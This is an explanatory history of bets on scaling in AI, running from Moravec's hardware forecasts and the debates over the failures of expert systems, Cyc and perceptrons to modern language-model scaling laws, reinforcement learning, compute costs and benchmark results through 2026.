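The date slipped by about forty years in a quarter of a century, mostly because of the smaller budget in the third column rather than the usual tendency of forecasts to stay a few decades away. Cutting the budget from a few billion dollars to $1,000 means waiting for prices to fall about three-million-fold, which takes over 30 years if they halve every 18 months. Raising the estimate of the computing power needed 100-fold adds another ten years. Moravec had stopped expecting anyone to pay for an Apollo programme for AI, and was instead estimating when the hardware would be cheap enough not to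 need one.

Moravec's 1976 forecast was wrong about prices. In the mid-1980s a workstation about as powerful as a PDP-10 cost around $10,000, so a million dollars bought about a hundred of them, not the million he had expected.

The 1998 estimate started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and movement at a million places about ten times per second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the estimate for matching the whole brain was 100 trillion instructions per second.

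Moravec thought Deep Blue supported this figure. A chess program on an ordinary computer used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's 200 million positions per second were equivalent to about 3 trillion instructions per second, or a thirtieth of a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check, since almost any fraction could have seemed plausible afterward. The result also depends on the program. A later experiment that slowed down Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, suggests it would have matched Kasparov on a home computer from 1994. That computer ran at very roughly 100 million instructions per second, so by the same reasoning Kasparov would have been using a millionth of his brainpower.

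### Whether hardware was enough

In the 1998 paper, Moravec also offered an explanation for AI's slow progress. From 1960 to 1990, he wrote, the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about a million instructions per second, because cheaper computers went to more researchers instead of giving each one more speed. Chess was the visible exception, since companies lent their best machines for the publicity. He compared computing power to a flood that would slowly cover the whole landscape of human abilities, from arithmetic in the lowlands to chess in the foothills to movement and social life on the peaks.

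In *PEER COMMENTARY ON MORAVEC'S PAPER*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked why growth in computing power should be expected to bring the same progress in every field. He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought speed was the limit there, and had chosen fields where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. A trend from the first group is poor evidence about the second. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous speed and enormous stores of knowledge, which accepts a good part of the objection.

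Hanson also asked whether, if computer speed determined the rate of progress, it would help to dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. In Moravec's worked example, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough computing power in year 20, and ten researchers with $10 million machines would have it in year 14. But he didn't believe that ten people could make enough attempts in that time. So progress in his own model depended on both computer speed and people trying things.

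Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence, reminded Moravec that the Fifth Generation project had also counted inferences per second and that not much had come of it. Duch thought intelligence required the right structure as well as speed, and that this structure was relatively simple to find for chess but much harder to find for everyday thinking. Anders Sandberg, another commentator, thought the retina might be a poor model for the rest of the brain, and his own rough count put the requirement 100 times higher. Moravec asked in reply whether a mouse, with a brain a thousandth the size of ours, could achieve human intelligence. The mouse example shows that size matters, which nobody had denied, but not that size is enough.

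In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) predicted that computer power would grow a thousand-fold over the next decade and make robots with a reptile's senses and movement possible. The computing power of research robots did grow that much, from about a million instructions per second in 1990 to about a billion by the end of the decade, but robots with a reptile's abilities did not follow. In 1998 he wrote that robots had not yet reached a lizard's competence and that he expected them to by 2010. In 2004 he put the vehicles his own company was building at "about the brainpower of a guppy", and no robot of 2010 could look after itself as a lizard does.

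The hardware forecast has done much better. In 2025 a graphics card for home computers, priced at about $2,000, passed 100 trillion arithmetic operations per second. These operations are simpler than the instructions Moravec was counting, but his forecast, made nearly three decades earlier, was at most a few years out. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected computers of this power to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, and he didn't say this would happen as soon as the hardware was available.

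In 1998 Moravec also predicted, almost in passing, that large computers "at the factory" would work through big sets of training examples, and that their makers would copy the results into many smaller machines, each "born" fully educated. Companies now train and distribute neural networks in much this way. But Moravec didn't expect them to use neural networks. He told Sandberg that for robots, more specialised ways of organising control and learning seemed "much superior".

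## Rival explanations of the earlier failures

Moravec thought AI had lacked computing power. Others blamed a mistaken philosophy, too little written knowledge, too much of it, or missing ideas. These explanations partly contradict one another, and the earlier cases can help in choosing between them. The table compares the cases using the four questions about inputs, costs and measures from the start of this history.

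| Case | Input that was to grow | Cost of a further unit | What people measured | Relation to general intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceptrons | Association units | Low, but properties such as parity needed exponentially many units | Accuracy at telling squares from circles, as a calculated curve | Rosenblatt gave no argument for one |
| GPS and other search programs | Subjects described to the program; computing speed | Programming work for each subject; ten times the computing for one more step, with ten choices per step | Kinds of problem solved, eventually eleven | Breadth was a sensible measure, but the problems were small puzzles |
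| Machine translation and toy worlds | Rules and dictionary entries; simulated worlds | Rising, because new entries and worlds had to fit the old ones | One carefully prepared demonstration each | The demonstrations needed very little of the knowledge that ordinary language needs |
| Expert systems and the Fifth Generation | Rules; inferences per second | Rising for rules, falling for speed | Accuracy at one job; peak speed | Each program had a single speciality |
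| Cyc | Assertions | 8 to 80 minutes of work, by various estimates | Number of assertions | The count showed how much people had entered, and little about what Cyc could do with it |
| Chess machines and Moravec's forecasts | Positions or operations per second | Falling almost every year | Chess ratings; speed compared with a brain | Ratings tracked chess alone, and the brain comparison covered only hardware |

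Only chess had both an input that kept getting cheaper and measurements of how performance changed with that input. Ernst and Newell came closest to measuring generality by counting the kinds of problem GPS could solve, but each new kind took them more work.

### What more of the same input would have done

An explanation of a failure should include what would have prevented it. More of the same input might have been enough, the method might have had to change, or there may be no evidence that the approach would ever have worked. The answer also depends on the goal used to judge a program, since several of these programs did well at the tasks they were built for.

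Greater speed was nearly enough by itself for Deep Blue to beat the world chess champion, but there is no evidence that even more speed would have enabled it to do anything other than play chess.

Adding rules worked for configuring DEC's orders, though it took more and more staff, but it probably couldn't widen an expert system's understanding. McCarthy (1983), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, complained that hardly any of these programs had the common sense of an ordinary person. MYCIN, for example, couldn't represent events happening in time, so it couldn't plan a treatment. McCarthy guessed that such a program would need a new foundation, to which people could move the old rules mostly unchanged.

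Perceptrons needed a new training method, because adding units helped only once people could train the middle layers. Search also needed new methods, which helped with problems that people can state exactly but not with describing everyday life.

There is no sign that adding more hand-written rules would have been enough for machine translation. After eight years of work at Georgetown, people still had to edit the output, and the programs that can now handle the ambiguous word "pen" in Bar-Hillel's example learned from text instead. The evidence that scaling would have failed is weaker for toy worlds, because nobody seriously tried to join a hundred of them together.

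Cyc is more informative because its builders did add the input. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, predicted that under a million frames (records of single concepts) would bring a significant gain in performance, through generalisation and analogy. They expected this to take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. In slides for a talk, Lenat (2019) gave the actual effort as 2,000 person-years and $200 million over 35 years. This was ten times the predicted labour, and the program still could not learn from ordinary text by itself. Cyc also passed the 10 million assertions that Lenat had named as the break-even point, without the change he expected.

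The Fifth Generation project made a similar test of inference speed, with a similar result. Moravec's prediction of human-level machines can't be judged yet, because he gave it until 2050.

### A mistaken philosophy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that AI researchers had inherited their main error from philosophy. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which he wrote with his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, traces the history of that error from Descartes, who assumed that understanding means forming representations out of simple elements. Hobbes described reasoning as "reckoning", Leibniz wanted an alphabet of human thoughts, and the young Wittgenstein defined the world as a totality of facts. The brothers argued that Newell and Simon had turned this rationalist tradition into a research programme.

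Newell and Simon's version was the physical symbol system hypothesis. They claimed, in part, that any symbol-manipulating system of "sufficient size" can be organised to show general intelligence. This is closer to a bet on scaling than anything they said in 1957, because size is a stated condition. But most of the difficulty is in organising the system, and the hypothesis includes no guidance on how to do that.

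Dreyfus held that people's everyday competence doesn't consist of explicit facts and rules, so no quantity of them would reproduce it. He had been making this case against AI since December 1965, when he argued that the field had stagnated after its early successes and that digital computers were near the limit of what they could do. He thought translation, good chess and much else would require machines more like brains.

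Papert (1968) replied in a long, scornful draft, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He had arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and the program had beaten Dreyfus soundly. More generally, Papert complained that Dreyfus never considered size. Even if the machines of the first decade had been too small for their tasks, one with a million times the capacity might succeed. Papert wrote that Dreyfus's theory of computation took account of "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". For instance, Dreyfus had written that programs could explore all possibilities in checkers to as many as twenty moves. With about seven legal moves at each turn, there are 8 × 10^16 such sequences, which would take some 2,500 years to explore at one per microsecond.

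Papert also rejected Dreyfus's argument about horse racing. Dreyfus had said that a bettor may need to consider any of endlessly many factors, such as whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod, and that a machine that leaves some out will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert answered that people leave things out too, and sometimes do worse than other people.

Papert's explanation was close to a bet on scaling. He thought intelligence comes from knowledge and operations on it, so an intelligent system would have to be large. He therefore saw the main obstacles as a lack of money and of talented people. He gave a hundred person-years of programming and a memory of a billion bits as examples of what might be unaffordable. Ordinary phones now have far more memory than that, and Cyc received twenty times as much labour. He was not forecasting what intelligence would require,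 but the result counts against the idea that earlier projects failed mainly because they were small.

Papert was more convincing about how to argue for a limit. A year later he and Minsky published limits on what perceptrons could compute, which they could prove because they had defined the machine exactly. Dreyfus had inferred a limit for all digital computers from the performance of a few small programs.

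Almost twenty years later, McCarthy (1986) made a related point in *Reply to Dreyfus's*. He agreed that nobody had solved the problem of common-sense knowledge, but said this didn't prove it unsolvable. He thought science simply takes a long time. Researchers had stated the problem in the 1950s, but only began in the late 1970s to formalise reasoning in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion.

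Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus suggested that a child who plays with liquids and solids for years may just be learning typical cases and how to respond to them, and that there may be no theory of everyday physics simpler than the list of those cases. McCarthy objected that separately learned skills don't explain how people combine facts from different sources. Sherlock Holmes, for example, worked out who stole a horse from the facts that the dog didn't bark and that the trainer was the dog's master.

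Dreyfus's diagnosis fits SHRDLU and Cyc fairly well. The builders of both had to make common knowledge explicit. Winograd could do this for one table, but Lenat's staff never finished doing it for the world. The diagnosis doesn't fit perceptrons, because Rosenblatt rejected the tradition that Dreyfus blamed. He wanted to build a physical system first and then study what it could learn to do, yet his machines also failed to scale. The Dreyfuses acknowledged that both camps had "deep, unrecognized problems". Their diagnosis doesn't address Moravec's robots either. The claim that digital computers were the wrong kind of machine turned out to be wrong, since the neural networks that now handle ordinary language run on them.

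### Too little knowledge

Lenat and Feigenbaum attributed the failure of general methods such as GPS to a lack of specific knowledge, and their best evidence came from DENDRAL. For a compound with the formula C20H43N, the program started with about 43 million possible structures. Knowledge of which bonds are chemically possible reduced these to 15 million, and rules for reading one kind of measurement, together with some basic chemistry, reduced them to about a million. Rules for reading a second kind, nuclear magnetic resonance data, left one. They noted that one could instead wait until about 1995 for a machine with 43 million processors, but that chemists could already supply the knowledge in 1965.

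The knowledge principle explains well why speed alone didn't rescue GPS and why the Fifth Generation's fast inference was disappointing. (The last step in the DENDRAL example also added new data about the compound, so knowledge doesn't account for all of the improvement.) Lenat and Feigenbaum also said clearly where their principle would not apply. If a task had a fixed goal, such as beating every human at chess, a large enough speedup might achieve it without more knowledge. Deep Blue's defeat of the world chess champion ten years later supported this.

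Their account fits expert systems less well. They estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence at many useful jobs, and that doubling that number would take a program much of the way to full expertise. But R1 was still a novice with about 750 rules. By the year of their paper it had 6,200, and the growth of its job explained only part of the increase.

Cyc tested the explanation directly. By then Lenat and Feigenbaum held a strong version of it, in which intelligent behaviour needed no unknown reasoning method. In 1984 Lenat had thought his earlier programs stalled mainly because they had a limited supply of heuristics. By 1987 he thought that their methods had probably been adequate and that they had started with too little knowledge to sustain progress.

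Lenat's own 2019 slides make the strong version hard to defend. They list what the two main approaches to AI had been waiting for. Systems based on logic had needed solutions to the problems of context, inconsistency and inefficiency, and to 147 other obstacles. Neural networks had needed faster processors, cheaper storage, much more training data and one design idea, convolution. Read literally, the list means that the logic-based approach, which was supposed to need only more knowledge, had needed about 150 solutions, while neural networks had needed mostly more scale. In their 1987 paper, Lenat and Feigenbaum had listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among wishes that would not come true. The slides for a 2018 talk on Cyc, SPE's *Why AI is only Half the Answer*, propose combining statistics with logic as the path to "real AI".

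### Too much hand-built knowledge

Richard Sutton, who works on programs that learn by trial and error, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Lenat's. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which satisfies them and helps for a while. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from general methods that use much more computing power. He named two such methods, search and learning. He argued that this happens because researchers plan as if computing power were fixed, although its price falls enormously over a period only slightly longer than a typical project.

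Besides chess, Sutton's examples are Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, entries that used detailed knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In Go, researchers spent years looking for ways to avoid search, and Sutton thinks these efforts proved irrelevant or worse once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves.

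The essay's explanation fits XCON and Cyc well, and it also fits hand-written translation rules. XCON and Cyc were useful, but both depended on people entering human knowledge, and adding more never became easy enough to continue indefinitely.

GPS fits Sutton's explanation much less well. It was a general search method that kept its subject matter separate, which sounds like what Sutton recommends. It still failed because of the combinatorial explosion, and the programs that did better, such as DENDRAL, contained more human knowledge. Perceptrons also fit poorly. They learned from examples and had little built-in knowledge, but making them bigger didn't help much on hard problems. Moravec relied directly on computing getting cheaper, and his predicted dates for robots were still wrong.

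Sutton could answer that he recommends methods that keep improving as computing power grows, and that neither blind search nor a single layer of weights is one of them. He says that massive computation paid off in speech and games once "a means was found to put it to good use". But researchers had to find that means, which in Go included a way for programs to learn how good an unfinished position is. Until then, faster computers had helped Go programs far less than chess programs. Sutton also chose cases in which computation eventually succeeded, so his essay can't show how often a general method gets a thousand times more computing and still fails.

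The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He objected that human ingenuity had moved into designing the networks and collecting and labeling the training examples. His main example was convolution, in which a network applies the same small detector at every position in a picture, so that it can recognize a cat anywhere in the picture. He thought a network that had to learn this for itself would need many orders of magnitude more computation. He wanted people to count the total cost of a method, including the human work and the electricity.

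Brooks was right that modern networks contain human knowledge, and Sutton concedes this when he mentions convolution. But people only had to invent convolution once, and every later network can use it, while Cyc needed another few minutes of a person's time for each new assertion. Brooks's point about data is stronger, because if people must label every example, their work grows with the size of the training set, which makes the method more like Cyc.

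### Missing ideas

McCarthy's explanation, that nobody had yet had the necessary ideas, hardly changed over three decades. In slides from March 2004, he asked whether more of the same would produce human-level AI, such as another 1,000-fold increase in computer speed, more axioms in Cyc or bigger neural networks. He answered no, and said that fundamental new ideas were most likely necessary. He still estimated that human-level AI was anywhere from five to 500 years away.

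Perceptrons support his view, and so does the General Problem Solver, whose makers couldn't give it a way to find its own heuristics. Lenat's 150 obstacles also seem to have required new ideas. Chess is the exception, since most of the progress from Belle onward came from faster chips and careful tuning.

Almost any failure is compatible with a missing idea. The explanation is more useful when someone says beforehand which idea is missing, as McCarthy did for Go. He thought that programs played it badly because researchers had barely begun to work out how to analyse parts of a position separately and then combine the results. Go did need a new idea, but a different one. Within about a dozen years, programs were beating the best players by learning to evaluate positions from enormous numbers of games, without anyone first working out how to analyse the parts.

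McCarthy also knew that a learning system might reach human-level performance without its makers understanding how, and he thought that approaches that imitate biology "should work eventually" if they became more general.

A combination of Sutton's and McCarthy's explanations fits the six cases best. For scaling to work, the input has to get cheaper, which rules out hand-written rules and assertions. There also has to be a known method that keeps turning more of the input into better performance at the intended task, and simple perceptrons, GPS and the Fifth Generation machines had no such method for general intelligence. Dreyfus's diagnosis still gives a reason to doubt that people can write down common sense. Lenat's still supports the view that programs need a great deal of knowledge, but not that people have to write it.

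This combined explanation is much easier to apply in hindsight. Nobody could tell in 1958, just by looking, that association units were a dead end for connectedness or that searching more positions per second would take chess machines to the world title. People learned the limits of association units from Minsky and Papert's proofs, and Thompson's matches gave the first good evidence that search speed would be enough in chess.

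## Neural networks and computing power since 2020

Thompson's matches covered a single game, but in 2020 researchers at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, measured the same kind of relation for programs that handle ordinary language. Today's bet on scaling began with their measurements. The plan was to increase compute, along with the amount of text and the network size that compute makes possible.

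### The 2020 scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) studied language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. These are neural networks that predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training uses backpropagation to adjust the weights so that the actual next token becomes more probable.

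The measure of performance is called the loss. It is the average, over all tokens in a test text, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in this study's vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8.

The researchers varied the number of weights from 768 to 1.5 billion and the training text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also changed the network's shape, the length of the passages and the number of examples in each training step. Shape hardly mattered, since changing the ratio of width to depth 40-fold had only a slight effect on the loss. Scale mattered a great deal. With the best division of compute between network size and training length, the loss *L* followed a simple formula:

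*L* = (3.1 × 10^8 / *C*)^0.050

Here *C* is the training compute in petaflop-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10^19 floating-point operations. The effect of ten times more compute works out as follows:

1. With 1 petaflop-day, the loss is (3.1 × 10^8)^0.05, or about 2.66.
2. With 10 petaflop-days, it is (3.1 × 10^7)^0.05, or about 2.37.
3. The ratio is 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, whatever the starting point. So each tenfold increase cuts the loss by about 11%.
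4. In terms of probabilities, the typical chance that the model gives to the correct token rises from about 7% to 9.4%.

Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times more compute. According to *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 100 times more compute than the model before, so compute also grew about a million-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-4.

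Kaplan and colleagues tested a range of eight powers of ten in compute and saw no sign of the trend flattening at the upper end. But they noted that it had to flatten eventually, because the loss can't fall below the inherent unpredictability of text. Their largest model was far smaller than the ones companies later built, so applying the formula to GPT-4 meant extrapolating a long way.

### The 2022 revision

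Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the 2020 advice on dividing compute between model size and training text was wrong. For ten times more compute, the earlier work had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times more text. The DeepMind group trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

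"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) traced much of its disagreement with the 2020 study, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", to training schedules. A training run makes large adjustments to the weights at first and smaller ones toward the end. The 2020 study used the same schedule for every model and measured the loss partway through. A run planned to stop at that point would have reached a lower loss, so the method made training on small amounts of text look less effective than it was. This led to the advice to put most of any extra compute into larger models.

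DeepMind tested the new advice by training a model called Chinchilla. It had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, while the company's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training each model took about the same amount of computation. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, including a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects, where it scored 67.5%, over seven points above Gopher.

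Hoffmann's formula has a separate term for each source of error:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that no amount of scale can remove, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the error from having a finite network, and the third is the error from finite text and training. Compute is roughly 6*ND*.

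The published constants turned out to be faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in a published graph and fitted the formula again. The new fit supports a best ratio of about 20 tokens per weight, which Chinchilla itself had used, whereas the published fit implied about 70. The published margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. One of the original researchers confirmed that the faulty fit was caused by the fitting program stopping too early. Rounding the constants for publication had made the fit worse.

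The table shows what both versions imply for Chinchilla and for a model with ten times its compute, split equally between size and text. It also includes the 2020 formula, but that formula's losses come from different text and a different set of tokens, so only the size of the drop in loss is comparable.

| Fit | Starting compute | Loss | Loss with ten times more compute | Loss with unlimited scale |
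| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 1 petaflop-day | 2.66 | 2.37 | 0 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | Chinchilla, about 6,800 petaflop-days | 1.94 | 1.86 | 1.69 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected | Chinchilla, about 6,800 petaflop-days | 1.97 | 1.92 | 1.82 |

By the corrected fit, 92% of Chinchilla's loss was the part that scaling can't remove. Even so, language models have improved greatly since 2022, so a small drop in loss can accompany a large gain in ability. The formula doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when.

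Extrapolating the Chinchilla formula is also risky. In tests in *Skaling* (2026), its error was about three to seven times larger for models far outside the range used to fit it than for models inside that range. A newer formula did much better in one of these tests and only slightly better in another.

Companies have also moved away from the 2022 advice. Training on 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that budget doesn't include the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers now train small models on far more text than this because small models are cheap to run.

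### How the input changed

Both scaling laws describe pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They explain why companies began building much larger models, but they cover only part of how companies build them now. Pre-training on ever more text stalled as the main source of progress, by the account of Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, and since late 2024 two other uses of compute have taken over:

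- Reinforcement learning. After pre-training, the model attempts difficult problems and gets feedback on its answers, often from a program that can check them. Training then makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely.
- Inference, which is the running of the finished model. A "reasoning" model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and longer chains take more compute for every question.

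Ord estimated how much additional inference compute and reinforcement learning each improve performance. In OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, 100 times more inference compute raised the score on a competition mathematics exam from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A later chart for the next model, o3, was fairly consistent with this estimate, with 10,000 times more training raising the score from about 26% to 88%.

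The early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute, because reinforcement learning had started as perhaps 1% of it. By July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 appeared to use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. From there, ten times more reinforcement learning raises total training compute 5.5 times. By Ord's rough estimate, matching the gain from one GPT generation takes a million times more reinforcement learning. Starting from Grok 4, which used 200,000 processors, that would require a million data centres the size of xAI's and five years of the world's electricity. He expected another jump or two beyond GPT-5 (released in August 2025), after which gains of this kind would require large increases in total compute.

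*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) is a reply to Ord from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Epoch AI mainly objects that Ord's estimate rests on a few points read from OpenAI's charts, and that better training algorithms can change the slope a great deal. In one study, a tuned method gained more than twice as much as a standard one from the same increase in compute. Epoch AI also objects that OpenAI left the scale off the o1 chart, but this is less serious, since Ord also reproduces a later version with the scale marked. Epoch AI accepts that more inference often gives better returns than more reinforcement learning, so the dispute is mainly about how large the gap is and how long it will last.

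The measured laws for reinforcement learning are weaker than those for pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that success rates follow an S-curve as compute grows, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off at a ceiling. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no scaling law covers every kind of task a program might train on.

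Reinforcement learning may also do something different from pre-training. For *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train two medium-sized open models on 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other subjects one got better while the other got worse. They then compared the strategies one model used before and after training, in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, and 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question.

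This looks more like choosing better among existing strategies than learning new ones, though the evidence is inconclusive. A strategy that the original model used once in a hundred attempts would be missing from 16 answers about 85% of the time. The experiment was also tiny by commercial standards, with 200 training steps.

Recent progress has been only partly "more of the same". The networks are still transformers, a design from 2017, and backpropagation still adjusts their weights. But a prediction in 2020 that pre-training on more text would be enough would have missed the source of many of the gains since 2024. Someone who expected progress to come from more compute in general would have been closer to right, but could not have said in advance how it would be used.

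### What the compute costs

The price of compute keeps falling, unlike the cost of writing rules for XCON or assertions for Cyc, but the companies' use of compute has grown much faster than its price has fallen. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) estimated that training compute for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. If compute halves in price every two years, that growth means spending 2.8 times as much each year. Compute for reinforcement learning had grown faster still, about tenfold between o1 and o3, and Epoch AI expected that pace to end once reinforcement learning used as much compute as the rest of training.

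Spending is now far greater than in any earlier case in this history. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft invested about $410 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres and equipment, and after the first quarter of 2026 they planned to invest about $725 billion that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. These figures include computers for running models and for ordinary business, not only for training.

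Epoch AI estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion by the end of 2025, up from about $6.4 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic a year earlier. Annualised revenue is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so it is higher than what these growing companies took in over the year.

Using a model of a given ability gets cheaper quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost generally falls by a factor of five to ten each year, but warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones may look better on benchmarks than they are. The falling cost helps people who want today's abilities next year more than it helps a company trying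 to reach abilities that no model has yet.

### The record to November 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, so it can still measure progress after a single benchmark saturates. By Epoch AI's published figures, the best model scored 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. The gain from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year. The slowdown that Ord expected had not appeared in this index a year after he wrote, though that is still compatible with his "jump or two".

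Progress appears to be faster in models that companies have not released. From August to October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but was very uncertain about that estimate.

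That finding matters for the scaling bet because it suggests that AI models now help people make the refinements that compute alone doesn't provide. But outsiders can't check most of the evidence, since Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR thought this removed most of its best evidence. METR also warned that its index covers easily checked tasks, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

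METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR uses a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by how long people take to do it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. The set had too few long tasks that a strong model would fail.

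On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation using a new suite of tasks. The new suite adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that models including GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. An increase from 3.5 minutes to 40 hours in the three and a half years after GPT-4's release is about nine and a half doublings, or one every four and a half months, so a faster recent rate is plausible. This is only a rough check, because METR changed the tasks along the way and the human times for the longest new ones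 are estimates.

Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and no such program exists for these tasks. The rising curve therefore measures performance on checkable work, which is a large part of programming but a smaller part of most other jobs.

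ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March. In July Claude Opus 5 scored 30%. The foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with two versions of the harness, which is the software that connects a model to the games:

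| Harness | What it includes | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | The same set-up for every company's models | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game | 99.9% |

The 62.7% figure is the fair one for comparing models. The 37-point difference shows how much a score can depend on ordinary software around the same network. Compute growth also explains little of the rise from March to September, unless scores on this test are extremely sensitive to it. If training compute grew fourfold a year, it would only have doubled in those six months.

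### How forecasts have done

AI researchers surveyed in 2022 badly underestimated how quickly AI would progress. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded two surveys that asked researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones. The forecasts of the 352 who answered in 2016 looked well calibrated by 2023. Six milestones had arrived earlier than the median forecast, and six had arrived later or had not yet been reached. Of the milestones in a similar survey from the summer of 2022, AI had reached nine by the time of grading. All nine came earlier than the median forecast, and eight fell outside the researchers' 90% range.

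Some of those milestones had already happened when the researchers made their predictions. A program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but they expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five more, which they had put four to ten years away. Alexander suspects that people choose a delay that sounds reasonable for an easy, medium or hard problem, whatever the year, which would mean the 2016 group was partly lucky. Over the six years between the surveys, the median predicted date moved back by three years.

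Forecasters who followed the field closely did better with trends. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, predicted values for the end of 2025:

| Measure | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
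| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

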